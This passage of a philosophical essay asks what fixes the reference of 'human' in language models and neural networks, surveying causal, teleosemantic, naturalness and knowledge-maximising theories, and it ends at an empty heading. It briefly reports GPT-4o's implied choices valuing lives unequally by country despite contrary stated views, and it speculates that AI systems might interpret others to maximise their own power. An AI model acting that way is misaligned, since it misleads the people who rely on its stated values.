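
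Musker and Pavlick are cautious about their positive result for the same reason. Psychologists usually assume that success on the mop stories depends on experience of physical objects and people's goals. GPT-4 succeeded after learning only from text, or at most from text and images. They infer that the test may not detect understanding based on such experience in people either, and ask what further evidence would be enough to show it.

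*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, reports that scores on one test of moral reasoning fell substantially when researchers changed the prompt or the language. This suggests that the models were partly matching the form of the questions rather than reasoning from stable principles. A model's choices can also conflict with its stated views. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o's choices between outcomes implied that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, though its answer to a direct question might contradict this. A model could likewise call an emulation human and then ignore it when choosing whom to protect.

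Mistakes are no easier to interpret. A detector that misses a man standing with his legs together may have misapplied a concept that refers to humans, or correctly applied one that covers only things that look enough like the people in its training pictures. Its makers would call either one an error, because they wanted it to find people. Testing the detector on more pictures would show more precisely which people it misses, but each miss would have the same two possible explanations.

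## Can a language model's word "human" inherit its reference from speakers?

Tests show which things a model calls human, but not what its word "human" refers to. On the causal theory of reference, that may depend on how earlier speakers used the word. People have long used "human" to talk about real people, and language models learned the word from their writing. If a model can inherit a word's reference, as a child does when learning a name from others, its "human" refers to whatever ours does, even if the model misclassifies things.

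### Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words may inherit their reference from speakers. They imagine ants crossing sand that happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who sends the same sentence as a text message. The trail isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.

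Luke first heard of Peano from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. As in Kripke's examples, his use of the name still refers to Peano, because its history leads back through the article and earlier speakers to Peano.

Suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Sceptics object that a model receives only strings of symbols, and the shape of a string does not determine what it is about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories that connect them to things in the world. The model may have no access to those histories, but Luke still refers to Peano even though he is wrong about the history of the word he uses.

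They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to hold conversations on it, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. He could presumably also ask whether there were other humans outside, though he had never seen one.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument requires that a model belong to a community of speakers. They think a model's ability to converse normally is some evidence that it does, but they leave the question open. They discuss only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

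If they are right, a chatbot's "human" has the same extension as the English word. If a chatbot produced the sentence "this wax figure is human", the sentence would be false, just as Luke's message was, however closely the figure resembled the people in the chatbot's training data.

### Does borrowing a word require an intention?

Kripke requires each speaker in the chain to intend to keep the name's reference, because a causal link to earlier speakers is not enough. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark got it from people who were talking about the emperor, but now uses it for the aardvark. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument leaves out the intention to keep the reference.

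Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection. They point out that the intention needed to refer can't be very sophisticated, because small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model could have even a simple, implicit intention to follow its community's usage, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

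Steffen Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states but argues that their words can still inherit reference from speakers. On his account, the intention Kripke requires serves to make sure that a new user continues the old use of a word. People need this intention when they learn a word because they could choose to use it differently. After that, they keep its reference unless they form a conflicting intention. A model can't form one, and its developers have built it to use words as people used them in the training text. Koch concludes that this design makes the model continue the old use, as an intention does for a person.

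Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds this argument needlessly controversial. Models represent words by their statistical patterns, and we don't know that people learn words that way. A model also can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he was describing what developers design models to do, not how models do it. A person who can't see the beach ball can still use words that refer.

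Green thinks a speaker's words refer if the speaker produces them in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, which models can do. For example, he could pronounce the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Koch answers that the speaker must also intend to produce words of a particular language, since someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said "go". But Green can exclude the cough without mentioning intentions, because grammar has no influence on a cough, while it strongly influences what a model writes.

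The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that training continues a chain of communication. Training gives a model only word probabilities from people's posts, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The essay argues instead that a model's outputs can be true or false because its designers intended it to give true answers. Similarly, a thermostat has no intentions, but its display can be correct about the temperature because its makers designed it to be. On this view, if a copy of the same model came into existence by accident, without designers or training, its outputs would not count as statements.

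The comparison with counting understates how much a model learns. To predict the next word well, it has to capture a lot about how people use words, and the essay grants that the finished system contains something like a theory of meaning. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which may only repeat what people have published about such systems.

Koch and the essay both use the developers' purposes in place of the model's intentions. Developers who want true answers in English presumably also want "human" to mean what it means in English, so the two purposes usually lead to the same result. Few developers will have had a view about Neanderthals or brain emulations. But the essay also suggests that ChatGPT treats names roughly as detailed descriptions. If it treated "human" the same way, the word would apply to whatever fitted the descriptions well enough,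 as on the cluster reading.

### Water, oxygen and people

Ostertag's second objection applies even to a word's history among people. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" on Earth refers to H2O, and not to the XYZ of Twin Earth, because H2O was present in the word's history. Ostertag asks whether the same explanation rules out other candidate referents.

He compares it to explaining a disease. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. Untreated syphilis can explain why John developed paresis when two friends without syphilis did not. It cannot explain why John developed paresis when another patient with untreated syphilis did not, because both had the same condition.

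The history of "water" has the same limitation. It explains why the word does not refer to XYZ, which was never present. But H2O contains oxygen, so whenever people used "water" near H2O, they were also near oxygen. The causal chain leads back to both, so it cannot explain why "water" does not mean oxygen.

Deferring to chemists doesn't easily solve the problem, because chemists are also near oxygen whenever they are near water. Even if ordinary speakers defer only to how chemists use "water" when discussing pure samples, a chemist who wants a warm water bath and one who is studying the effects of isotopes may have different standards for what counts as "water". Something would still have to determine which of these uses everyone else defers to.

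"Human" has many more competing candidates for its referent. The history of its use leads back to primates, mammals and conscious subjects, as well as to living cells with human DNA. The past absence of whole-brain emulations doesn't rule them out either, because the word may refer to persons, which could include emulations.

This objection creates no special difficulty for models. People use "water" to refer to H2O, so something about how they use the word must keep it from referring to oxygen. Koch distinguishes fixing a word's reference from passing it on, and a model only needs to receive a reference that people have already fixed. If English speakers have somehow settled that "human" means a member of our species, a model can inherit that meaning even if it couldn't have chosen it itself. Otherwise, the meaning it inherits will be no more definite than theirs.

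### Is "human" the right sort of word?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that the causal argument may work for names and for words for natural kinds, but warn against extending it to language in general. The histories of "democracy" and "love" don't lead back to an object that someone once pointed at. What words such as "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking and where. If a chatbot wrote "we must protect us all", it would be unclear which group "us" referred to.

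They think the argument might cover kind words, which include "human", but they add that even the extensions of kind words are hard to state. They also object, more basically, that people, rather than words, refer to things. On their view, referring requires intentions and a mental model of the world, and language models have neither.

Koch extends the argument to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever bears a certain relation to actual samples. They include words for social kinds, such as "money", as well as words for natural kinds. On the kind reading, "human" is such a term. Koch's argument requires speakers to use "human" as a paradigm term, but it does not require humans to have a biological essence like the chemical structure of water. It does not settle which relation to the samples counts.

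If people instead use "human" for anything with enough of certain features, the model can acquire the word in a different way. Mandelkern and Linzen note that language models learn connections between words best. A model could learn from text that humans usually have parents, talk and walk upright. It could also learn how much each feature matters to people. It would need a causal history only for the words that describe those features.

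### Inheriting an ambiguity

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use ambiguous words to argue against inherited reference. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a baseball bat, assumes she means that, and thinks she is right. But what she said is false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker's intention is needed to determine what an ambiguous word means on a particular occasion. A model has no such intention, so nothing determines what its "bat" means.

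Mandelkern and Linzen think context can settle which sense of an ambiguous word a model is using. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", we can check whether the surrounding sentences are about fruit or birds. Researchers have also found that BERT, an early language model, represents the senses of an ambiguous word differently.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" identically whichever sense the writer intended. The network does start with the same numbers for either sense, but the surrounding words change them as it processes the sentence. Their point about encoding is therefore weak, though they could still deny that a difference in the numbers amounts to an intention.

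Context clarifies the meaning of "human" less well than that of "kiwi". It can often separate the biological sense from the moral one that Phillips found, as when someone praises a compassionate alien as a true human. But ordinary sentences like "humans need sleep" fit either a species or a kind of mind, so the surrounding words and a network's response to them may not distinguish the two.

A speaker can sometimes pass on an ambiguous word without knowing which meaning was intended. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, she can report this without knowing whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Her word "bat" then means whatever the first speaker meant. When a model repeats one author's sentence, its words might similarly mean what that author meant. But when it uses "human" in a new sentence, it draws on text by millions of authors, and there is no single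 speaker from whom the word could inherit its reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem for the name "Muhammad". Millions of people have that name, so the word in a model's output may have no main source. If the main source were a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot might refer to the boxer when telling another Muhammad his credit score.

"Human" has a clearer reference than "Muhammad", because nearly all of those authors were writing about the same beings. They disagree mainly about embryos, emulations and other borderline entities. A model that inherits the word's reference inherits the clear cases, and the cases that speakers have left undecided are undecided for the model too. More text by the same speakers would not settle them, though developers could choose a narrower meaning themselves.

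### If the word inherits nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn a great deal from chatbots. They argue that this is because readers supply an "ersatz meaning", treating the output as if a competent speaker had written it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot produces a sentence about bats, the reader naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal. Readers could interpret a trail left by an ant in the same way.

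Others compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopier has no intentions, but its copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models preserve meaning like this. They imagine a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same internal values and outputs as one trained on English speakers' text.

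But an externalist would expect this result. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth also matched internally but referred to different liquids by "water". Likewise, the words of two identical models could refer to different things if the models had learned them from different communities. The thought experiment shows that meaning leaves no separate trace inside the model, which externalists already accept as possible.

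Baggio and Murphy suggest, as a compromise, that an AI system's summary can be *about* electrons even if the system can't refer to them. They want to keep some way of judging outputs true or false, since otherwise the truth of a chatbot's sentence would depend entirely on how someone chose to interpret it.

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a chatbot that produces the sentence "an emulation is not human" makes no claim. A biologist could read the sentence as a statement about species and a lawyer could read it as a statement about rights, and neither would be misunderstanding the chatbot. A robot controlled by the same model might still rescue some things from a fire and leave others behind. Its designers could complain that it had not rescued everyone they considered human, but on this view they could not say that it had misapplied the word "human", because the model's word has no reference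 of its own.

When a person writes an instruction to "preserve humans," the word "humans" refers to whatever it does in that person's usage, even if nothing the model writes refers to anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that a history of human use can explain how a model's words connect to earlier uses while leaving much about their reference unexplained. The system's response depends on how it processes the word, so it could protect the wrong things even if the instruction is perfectly definite.

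### When "Human" labels a turn in a conversation

Later training might also give the word a new reference, as the aardvark's owner did by naming it "Napoleon". Koch agrees that a conflicting intention can change what a speaker's word refers to, and notes that developers could train an AI system to depart from human usage. Some developers have already given "Human" a special use as a label in chat transcripts.

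Anthropic's *Legacy API*, the documentation for an older way of sending text to the company's Claude models, requires the first turn of a conversation to be labelled "Human". It recommends alternating "Human" turns with turns labelled "Assistant". W3Schools' *AWS Amazon Anthropic Claude* reports that Anthropic also trained and fine-tuned Claude on text containing these labels.

The label "Human" does not guarantee that a human wrote the words after it. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, changed one of its programs to put a ready-made instruction under that label. The instruction was for Claude to complete code according to what "the user" wanted, so it referred to the user in the third person. Another program could send a whole conversation under the same label without anyone typing a word.

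This use of "Human" marks a role in a conversation. It would apply to a program that sent a message, but not to a newborn baby or anyone else who has never used the chatbot. If this use replaced the ordinary one, a system told to preserve humans might protect whatever was sending it messages.

The label "human" at the start of a chat turn more likely gives the model a second use of the word than replaces the first. Its fixed position distinguishes it from "human" in a sentence about biology. A person with a pet called Napoleon can use the name for both the pet and the emperor. Researchers could test whether the two uses of "human" affect each other by asking a model, before and after chat training, whether programs that send messages and people who don't are human.

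Another causal theory allows reference to change without anyone intending it. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information speakers associate with it, and that this source can change over time. Koch suggests that a model's equivalent of this information is its data about which words occur near the name. On this view, many automated messages might change what the label referred to. The reference of the ordinary word "human" would be much harder to change, because the text the model learned it from is overwhelmingly about people.

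Developers could also deliberately change how a model uses the ordinary word "human", for example by rewarding it for calling emulations human. If they believed that emulations were human and wanted to correct the model's mistake, Koch's account suggests that the word would keep its old reference. If they wanted to widen the word's meaning, it might acquire a new reference. The rewards and the resulting model could be the same in both cases, so no test of the model alone could show which had happened.

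## What fixes the reference of a representation inside a network?

A language model may inherit the reference of its word "human" from the people who wrote its training text, but a network also has internal states that are not words. For example, a network trained on photographs may develop a pattern of activity, H, that occurs whenever it processes a picture of a person. Something about the network, its history or its surroundings would have to make H refer to humans and not to something that often accompanies them. The training examples alone cannot do this, because an enormous number of categories fit them equally well.

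### How many categories fit the examples?

In Putnam's example, every creature has both a heart and a kidney or has neither. Suppose someone learns a category that includes the creatures with both organs and excludes those with neither. Four rules agree with everything this person has encountered:

| Rule | Both organs | Heart only | Kidney only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a heart | In | In | Out | Out |
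| Has a kidney | In | Out | In | Out |
| Has both | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Has at least one | In | In | In | Out |

We can count the rules for any number of properties. With k yes-or-no properties, there are 2^k possible combinations. The examples settle two of them, since things with every property are in the category and things with none are out. Each of the other 2^k - 2 combinations could be in or out, so the number of different extensions that fit the examples is:

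2^(2^k - 2)

This gives 4 extensions for two properties and 64 for three. For "human", we can use five properties: human ancestry, a human genome, a human body shape, speech and consciousness. These give 2^30 extensions, or about 1.07 billion. One contains everything with human ancestry, and another contains everything conscious. Most are much stranger, such as the one that contains only things with exactly one of the five properties or all five.

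In real examples, the five properties don't always occur together, and the exceptions help narrow down what "human" refers to. A person who can't speak has the other four properties and is human. A dog is conscious and a statue has a human shape, but neither is human. Each newly labelled combination halves the number of possible extensions, so these three reduce it from 1.07 billion to about 134 million. If a learner instead starts from the 1.07 billion and assumes that gaining one of the properties never makes a human non-human, 7,579 extensions remain, including the one based on ancestry and the one based on consciousness.

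More examples of the usual kind don't reduce the number of candidate referents. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that even the best possible predictor is defined only for inputs that could occur in the data. Two networks could therefore both classify ordinary photographs perfectly and give different answers for every other input.

Each network still gives some answer to an unusual input, so the test it applies corresponds to one of the billion extensions. If H referred to whatever passes this test, the network could never misclassify anything, because whatever it classified as human would be human in the network's sense of the term.

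### Human, or human or mannequin?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the theories he had in mind start from the idea that a mental state refers to whatever causes it. Suppose that people cause H, but a convincing mannequin does too. We want to say that the network mistook the mannequin for a human. But if H refers to whatever causes it, it refers to anything that is a human or a mannequin, and the network was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

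The problem also arises without mistakes. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of a dog when no dog is nearby, so something other than a dog causes the thought. Similarly, the word "passport" might activate a language model's representation of humans.

The causal chain from a person to H also has several steps. Light reflects off the person into a camera, the camera records the brightness of each pixel, and the network's early layers respond to edges in the picture. Each step helps cause H, so we need a reason to say that H refers to the person and not to the pixels.

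The qua problem would remain even if only people ever caused H. The problem is to say which kind the people in the examples are examples of ("qua" is Latin for "as"). Each person is an organism, a primate and a member of *Homo sapiens*, and most are also self-aware persons in Locke's sense, so "the same kind as the examples" could mean any of these kinds.

Pictures labelled "not human" can rule out some of the broader kinds that the concept might refer to. A picture of an oak tree rules out organisms, and a picture of a chimpanzee rules out primates. But there are no photographs of living Neanderthals to show whether the kind is our species or the whole genus *Homo*. Pictures of newborn babies labelled "human" count against Locke's persons, but not against a looser psychological kind that includes beings who will later become persons.

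When someone introduces a word by pointing at a sample, her thoughts may help fix what the word refers to. If she means "this kind of animal", the word refers to an animal species and not to a type of mind. This partly restores the older view that reference depends on a description, since the sample must now fit the word "animal". The people who label photographs for a network may also have an animal species in mind, but the network receives only their labels.

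### Causes and correlations

One way to avoid the disjunction problem is to count only some of H's causes. David Chalmers describes such a rule in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by which a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Researchers who study networks often rely on this idea. For example, they train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from a network's activity whether it has just processed a picture of a cat. If the probe does well, the activity carries information about cats.

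A probe cannot separate properties that always occur together. If researchers trained one probe to detect human ancestry and another to detect the ability to speak, using pictures in which every individual had both or neither, the two sets of labels would be identical and so would the probes. A representation can also correlate more strongly with the wrong property. Freiesleben mentions networks that may distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Such a network's representation for wolves may correlate better with snow than with wolves.

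We could count only causes in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This would exclude a mannequin that causes H only at dusk, but not one that causes it at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who confuses foxes with dogs even in normal conditions. Perhaps this person has no concept of dogs, only one of the dog family. A network that confuses people with mannequins in good light might likewise have no concept of humans.

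In Fodor's own solution, H refers to people because the dependence between its causes runs one way. Mannequins cause H only because they look like people, who also cause it. If people stopped causing H, mannequins would stop too, but people could still cause H if mannequins did not.

Fodor's account can pick out one of two things as the referent only if the network can tell them apart. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, were once indistinguishable, so anything that stopped a person from responding to one would also have stopped them from responding to the other. Neither response depended on the other in the one-way fashion Fodor requires. The same is true of a network's responses to people and to a mannequin that looks exactly like a person in pictures.

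Fodor's rule may also make H refer to an appearance. If people came to look completely different, they would no longer cause H, but the old arrangement of pixels still would. The link between the pixels and H therefore seems more basic than the link between people and H. Researchers can also switch on a pattern like H by changing numbers inside the network, whatever people look like.

Chalmers also describes rules on which a state represents X if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at X. Researchers test this by intervening on networks. In one experiment, they altered the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the researchers had not changed a general belief about where the tower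 was.

Suppose H makes a car brake. This is evidence that H has something to do with pedestrians, but it doesn't show whether H refers to members of our species, persons or conscious subjects, since braking protects all three equally well. Chalmers reports that few philosophers expect either information or use alone to give a complete theory. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories now combine the two, but combining them doesn't settle whether H picks people out by ancestry or by consciousness if everyone involved in its causes and effects has both.

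### Matching patterns across languages

Perhaps reference depends on how a network's representations relate to each other, not on the causes of each one separately. A language model represents a word as a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. These points are arranged similarly in models of different languages, so a program can line up English points with German ones without a dictionary, and "dog" lands near "Hund" and "cat" near "Katze".

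Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues from this success that models learn something about reference. He thinks we could not extract a bilingual dictionary this way if models had learned only how words are arranged, or which sentences follow from which.

The first step is doubtful. English and German speakers live in the same world, so they make similar inferences about dogs and animals. Two models that had learned only those inferences might have arrangements similar enough to match.

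Søgaard claims only that models have what he calls weak referential semantics, a relation between a model's representations and some other representation of the world, such as an image network's. Strong referential semantics would be a relation to the world itself.

An older objection to explaining reference by structure comes from Newman (1928). Given enough objects, we can always define relations among them that match any structure, so we learn almost nothing from a match alone except how many objects there are. Søgaard replies that researchers don't invent the relations in a language model. They measure the distances between its points in a fixed way, so finding that those distances match an independent set is a real discovery.

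His reply shows that the match isn't trivial, but it doesn't show that the match determines what "human" refers to. The English word would probably line up with the German "Mensch" whether each referred to a species or to a kind of mind, because the people described in both languages usually have the same ancestry, bodies and mental abilities. Landau and Keren (2026) argue more generally in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models cannot explain why a state represents one thing and not another. Even if all learners converged on the same structure, its reference might be ambiguous in the same way for all of them.

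### What training selected

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so the same column could serve as a pressure gauge. Whether it measures temperature or pressure depends on its function. On teleosemantic theories, which apply this idea to the mind, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and a mistake is a failure to perform a function, as when a heart fails to pump.

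The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, in which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The state acquires this function when evolution or learning recruits it to indicate that thing. Networks don't evolve as animals do, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that training is a form of artificial selection. If training kept H because it helped to identify people, then H has the function of indicating people, and it is an error if a mannequin later triggers it.

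Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends and mistakes become possible. This is less of a problem for networks, because developers can stop training at a definite moment. But Fodor also asked what would have happened if the misleading example had appeared just before learning ended. A mannequin shown during training would also have triggered H, so perhaps the network learned to detect "human or mannequin" all along.

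We can reply that labelers would have labeled the mannequin "not human", and training would have adjusted the network to stop responding to it. This reply relies on the labelers' intentions. Fodor considered such an appeal illegitimate because the theory was supposed to explain how any thought comes to be about anything, without assuming that someone already has thoughts. But the theory can still use the labelers' thoughts to explain what a network represents, because people who already had thoughts built the network. Their intentions will exclude mannequins, but probably won't settle whether a brain emulation is human.

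Dretske's strict definition of "indicate" raises another difficulty. H indicates humans only if the probability that a human is present, given H, is exactly one under the conditions that held during training. A network that misidentified even a few things as human during training might never have met this standard.

Millikan's version does not require such reliability. She calls the system that uses a state its consumer. On her view, the state represents whatever had to be present for the consumer to do the job it was selected for. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Snapping helped its ancestors survive only when the thing was food, so the state that triggers the snap represents food, even if what the frog snaps at is often something else.

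The philosopher Karen Neander argues that a frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, rather than food. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that the animal has, and a frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. On her account, a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has perceived it correctly, although it gets no meal.

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show how much the two accounts can differ. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red, and they enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the kimu's new brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, while on Neander's it means red. Pietroski thought Millikan's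 answer was implausible, because a kimu may know nothing about snorf and will walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag.

The same disagreement arises over a car that detects pedestrians. Its cameras can register a human shape but not human ancestry, so on Neander's account H represents the shape, and detecting a mannequin is correct. This resembles the cluster reading. On Millikan's account, if engineers kept the detector because it makes the car brake before hitting people, H represents people, and detecting a mannequin is an error. Accepting that function fixes reference therefore doesn't settle which of the two readings is right. However, Neander intended her account for perception, so H might represent a shape in the part of the network that processes images and something else in the part that plans actions.

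Millikan's rule also gives odd results if we apply it to training. The consumer is then the procedure that compares the network's output with the label. This procedure requires only that someone has labelled the picture "human", so H might represent whatever the labellers would call human, including any mannequins that fooled them. Another objection is that success depends on too many conditions. Eating a fly doesn't help a frog if the fly carries a disease, and braking doesn't help a pedestrian if the road is icy. It would be strange if H therefore meant "human on a road without ice".

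Function does not solve the qua problem either. The encyclopedia describes a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake and so lets it graze on higher ground. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects, so the gene may have no single function. A braking system that saves a pedestrian likewise saves an organism, a member of a species and a conscious subject, and its engineers may have wanted it to save all three.

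Two networks with the same training history can also work differently. Søgaard describes two language models that learn from the same text but start with different random values. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates them with Benny. If two image networks with the same training differed in this way, one relying on faces and the other on legs, Neander's rule could assign them different representations, while a rule that considered only the training data and the labels could not.

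### The pull of natural properties

Most of the 1.07 billion extensions are arbitrary mixtures of properties, and the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule that would eliminate them. Under this rule, when several candidates fit people's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. Lewis counted the fundamental properties of physics as the most natural, and other properties as less natural the harder they are to define in terms of the fundamental ones. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism because natural properties seem to attract words.

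Lewis's rule rejects categories that are too unnatural, such as Nelson Goodman's invented category "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Similarly, a learner's examples of humans also fit the category "human if born before the year 2100, and a mannequin if made afterwards", which the rule rejects for the same reason.

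Naturalness is less helpful for choosing among the serious candidates. Belonging to a species, having a certain range of genomes and being conscious would each need an enormously long definition in terms of physics, and nobody knows which would be shortest. Chalmers thinks consciousness may be fundamental. If so, it might be the most natural of the candidates, but this seems a poor reason to conclude that "human" refers to conscious beings.

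Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, also raises a dilemma for the view. Suppose people who know all the relevant facts and reflect carefully judge that a word refers to one thing, but something else is more natural. If the word refers to the more natural thing anyway, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe's borders are. But if the word refers to what people judge it does, naturalness seems to matter only because they already take it into account. For example, we take "gold" to exclude fool's gold because we want the word to pick out a single substance.

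Naturalness also matters more for some words than for others. "Mass" seems to refer to something natural, "weight" less so, and "Canberra" less still. Chalmers thinks this variation reflects our attitudes to the things the words refer to. If he is right, we can't assume that "human" works like "gold". People who use "human" for a biological kind may want it to have a natural boundary, while people who use it for those who deserve protection may not.

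Chalmers gives naturalness a limited role in cases where speakers' dispositions are irrational or don't settle what a word refers to. If a person makes mistakes in long sums, for example, naturalness may help explain why her plus sign still means addition and not some bizarre operation that fits her errors. Naturalness might also have a role in borderline cases of "human", since people have no settled view about many of them. But a network returns a score for every input. To argue that naturalness overrides those scores, someone would have to show that they are errors, like the mistakes in the sums, and not part of what determines the network's concept.

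### The interpretation that gives people the most knowledge

Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that what an AI system represents depends partly on its history and on the people around it. They think researchers are mistaken to search a network's internal calculations for its meaning. They compare this to examining a banknote's fibres to find out why it is valuable, when its value depends on how people use it.

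Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rejects a woman called Lucie for a mortgage. Its 150,000 or so connections do not explain why its output is about credit risk. But its developers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and this history connects its output to the risk the assessors were judging. By the same reasoning, labels written by people would connect H to humans.

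Deciding which parts of the history matter is difficult. Cappelen and Dever object that existing theories rely too much on peculiarities of human beings, such as our evolution, and want to replace those peculiarities with something more general. They adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to choose between the possible replacements.

In Williamson's story, Alex wrongly believes that he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and says that she has three traits, none of which she has. A woman in New Zealand called Ceres has all three. Alex's word "she" obviously refers to Bea, but it would refer to Ceres if we interpreted him so as to make as many of his beliefs true as possible. Williamson explains this by saying that we should interpret people so as to maximise their knowledge instead of their true beliefs. Alex knows something about Bea, because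 he can see that she is in front of him, but he knows nothing about Ceres.

Cappelen and Dever choose the theory of reference that gives the most knowledge to the people interpreting the system, because we interpret AI systems to learn things from them. If a car's detector outputs H and we take H to mean "human", we can learn that someone is in the road. We would be wrong less often if we took it to mean "human or mannequin", but we would also learn less. Since mannequins rarely stand in roads, the narrower meaning probably gives drivers more knowledge.

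But then H's reference depends partly on how common mannequins are where people use the detector. If lifelike robots filled the streets, detections read as "human" would often be false, and even a true one might be too lucky to count as knowledge. The wider meaning could then become the better interpretation, even though the network had not changed.

People also want to know different things. A doctor choosing a treatment would learn more from a detector of human bodies, while a judge deciding who can sign a contract would learn more from a detector of persons. Cappelen and Dever accept that interests affect the choice of theory. They add that AI systems, if they have interests, might prefer to interpret each other or us by principles that maximise their own knowledge or power.

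This approach leads to a hierarchy of theories. One theory states what a word refers to, another explains why, and a third explains why the second is correct for that language. Cappelen and Dever accept that the hierarchy could continue forever. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that meaning could depend on an endless chain of facts. He suggests that the principle of maximising knowledge might be a general theory of meaning from which more specific ones follow, so no further levels would be needed.

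### Could an AI's terms follow different rules?

All of these proposals assume that a single correct rule determines what the terms refer to. Eklund considers the possibility that AI systems' terms follow a different rule from ours. He describes a community whose word "water" applies to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, as well as to H2O. In their language, "water" refers to anything that fits the description they associate with it, so they are not making a mistake about chemistry when they call XYZ "water". Their judgements about unusual cases would differ systematically from ours, which would be good evidence that their language follows a different rule.

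This doesn't refute the view that reference depends on the outside world. Eklund points out that a creature might need some connection with its surroundings before it could have any thoughts or meaningful words, but that different rules could then apply to its particular words.

An AI system's representation of humans, H, could follow the other community's rule and refer to whatever fits a list of features, even though our word "human" refers to a kind. An AI might also have categories like Goodman's "grue". Eklund thinks languages with such categories are clearly possible, including ones so strange that we would struggle to understand them. He is more interested in languages whose whole structure differs from ours, and he speculates that a system could produce familiar-looking sentences with an unfamiliar underlying structure. But he also says that this speculation faces many problems, and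 that a system with no special faculty for language could still learn to use our sentences with their actual structure.

It would be hard to find out which rule an AI's terms follow. We can ask people whether they count XYZ as water, but a language model's answer may only repeat what philosophers have written, while the states that guide its actions follow some other rule. An image network can't answer the question. If H referred to whatever fits a list of visible features, developers who called it the network's concept of "human" would have mistranslated it.

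## Would different learners settle on the same boundary for "human"?

The rule that determines what an AI's terms refer to would matter less if learners never formed categories as strange as "grue". The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that learners of many designs come to use the same concepts because the world's structure makes those concepts useful. If this is true of "human", an AI system will draw roughly the same boundary as people do. Experiments can test this hypothesis because it predicts which categories learners form, whereas Lewis used naturalness to explain what words refer to.

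In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposes that most physical systems have short summaries, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will find them. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. His examples of the abstract things people care about are trees, cars and "other humans".

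### Reasons to expect agreement

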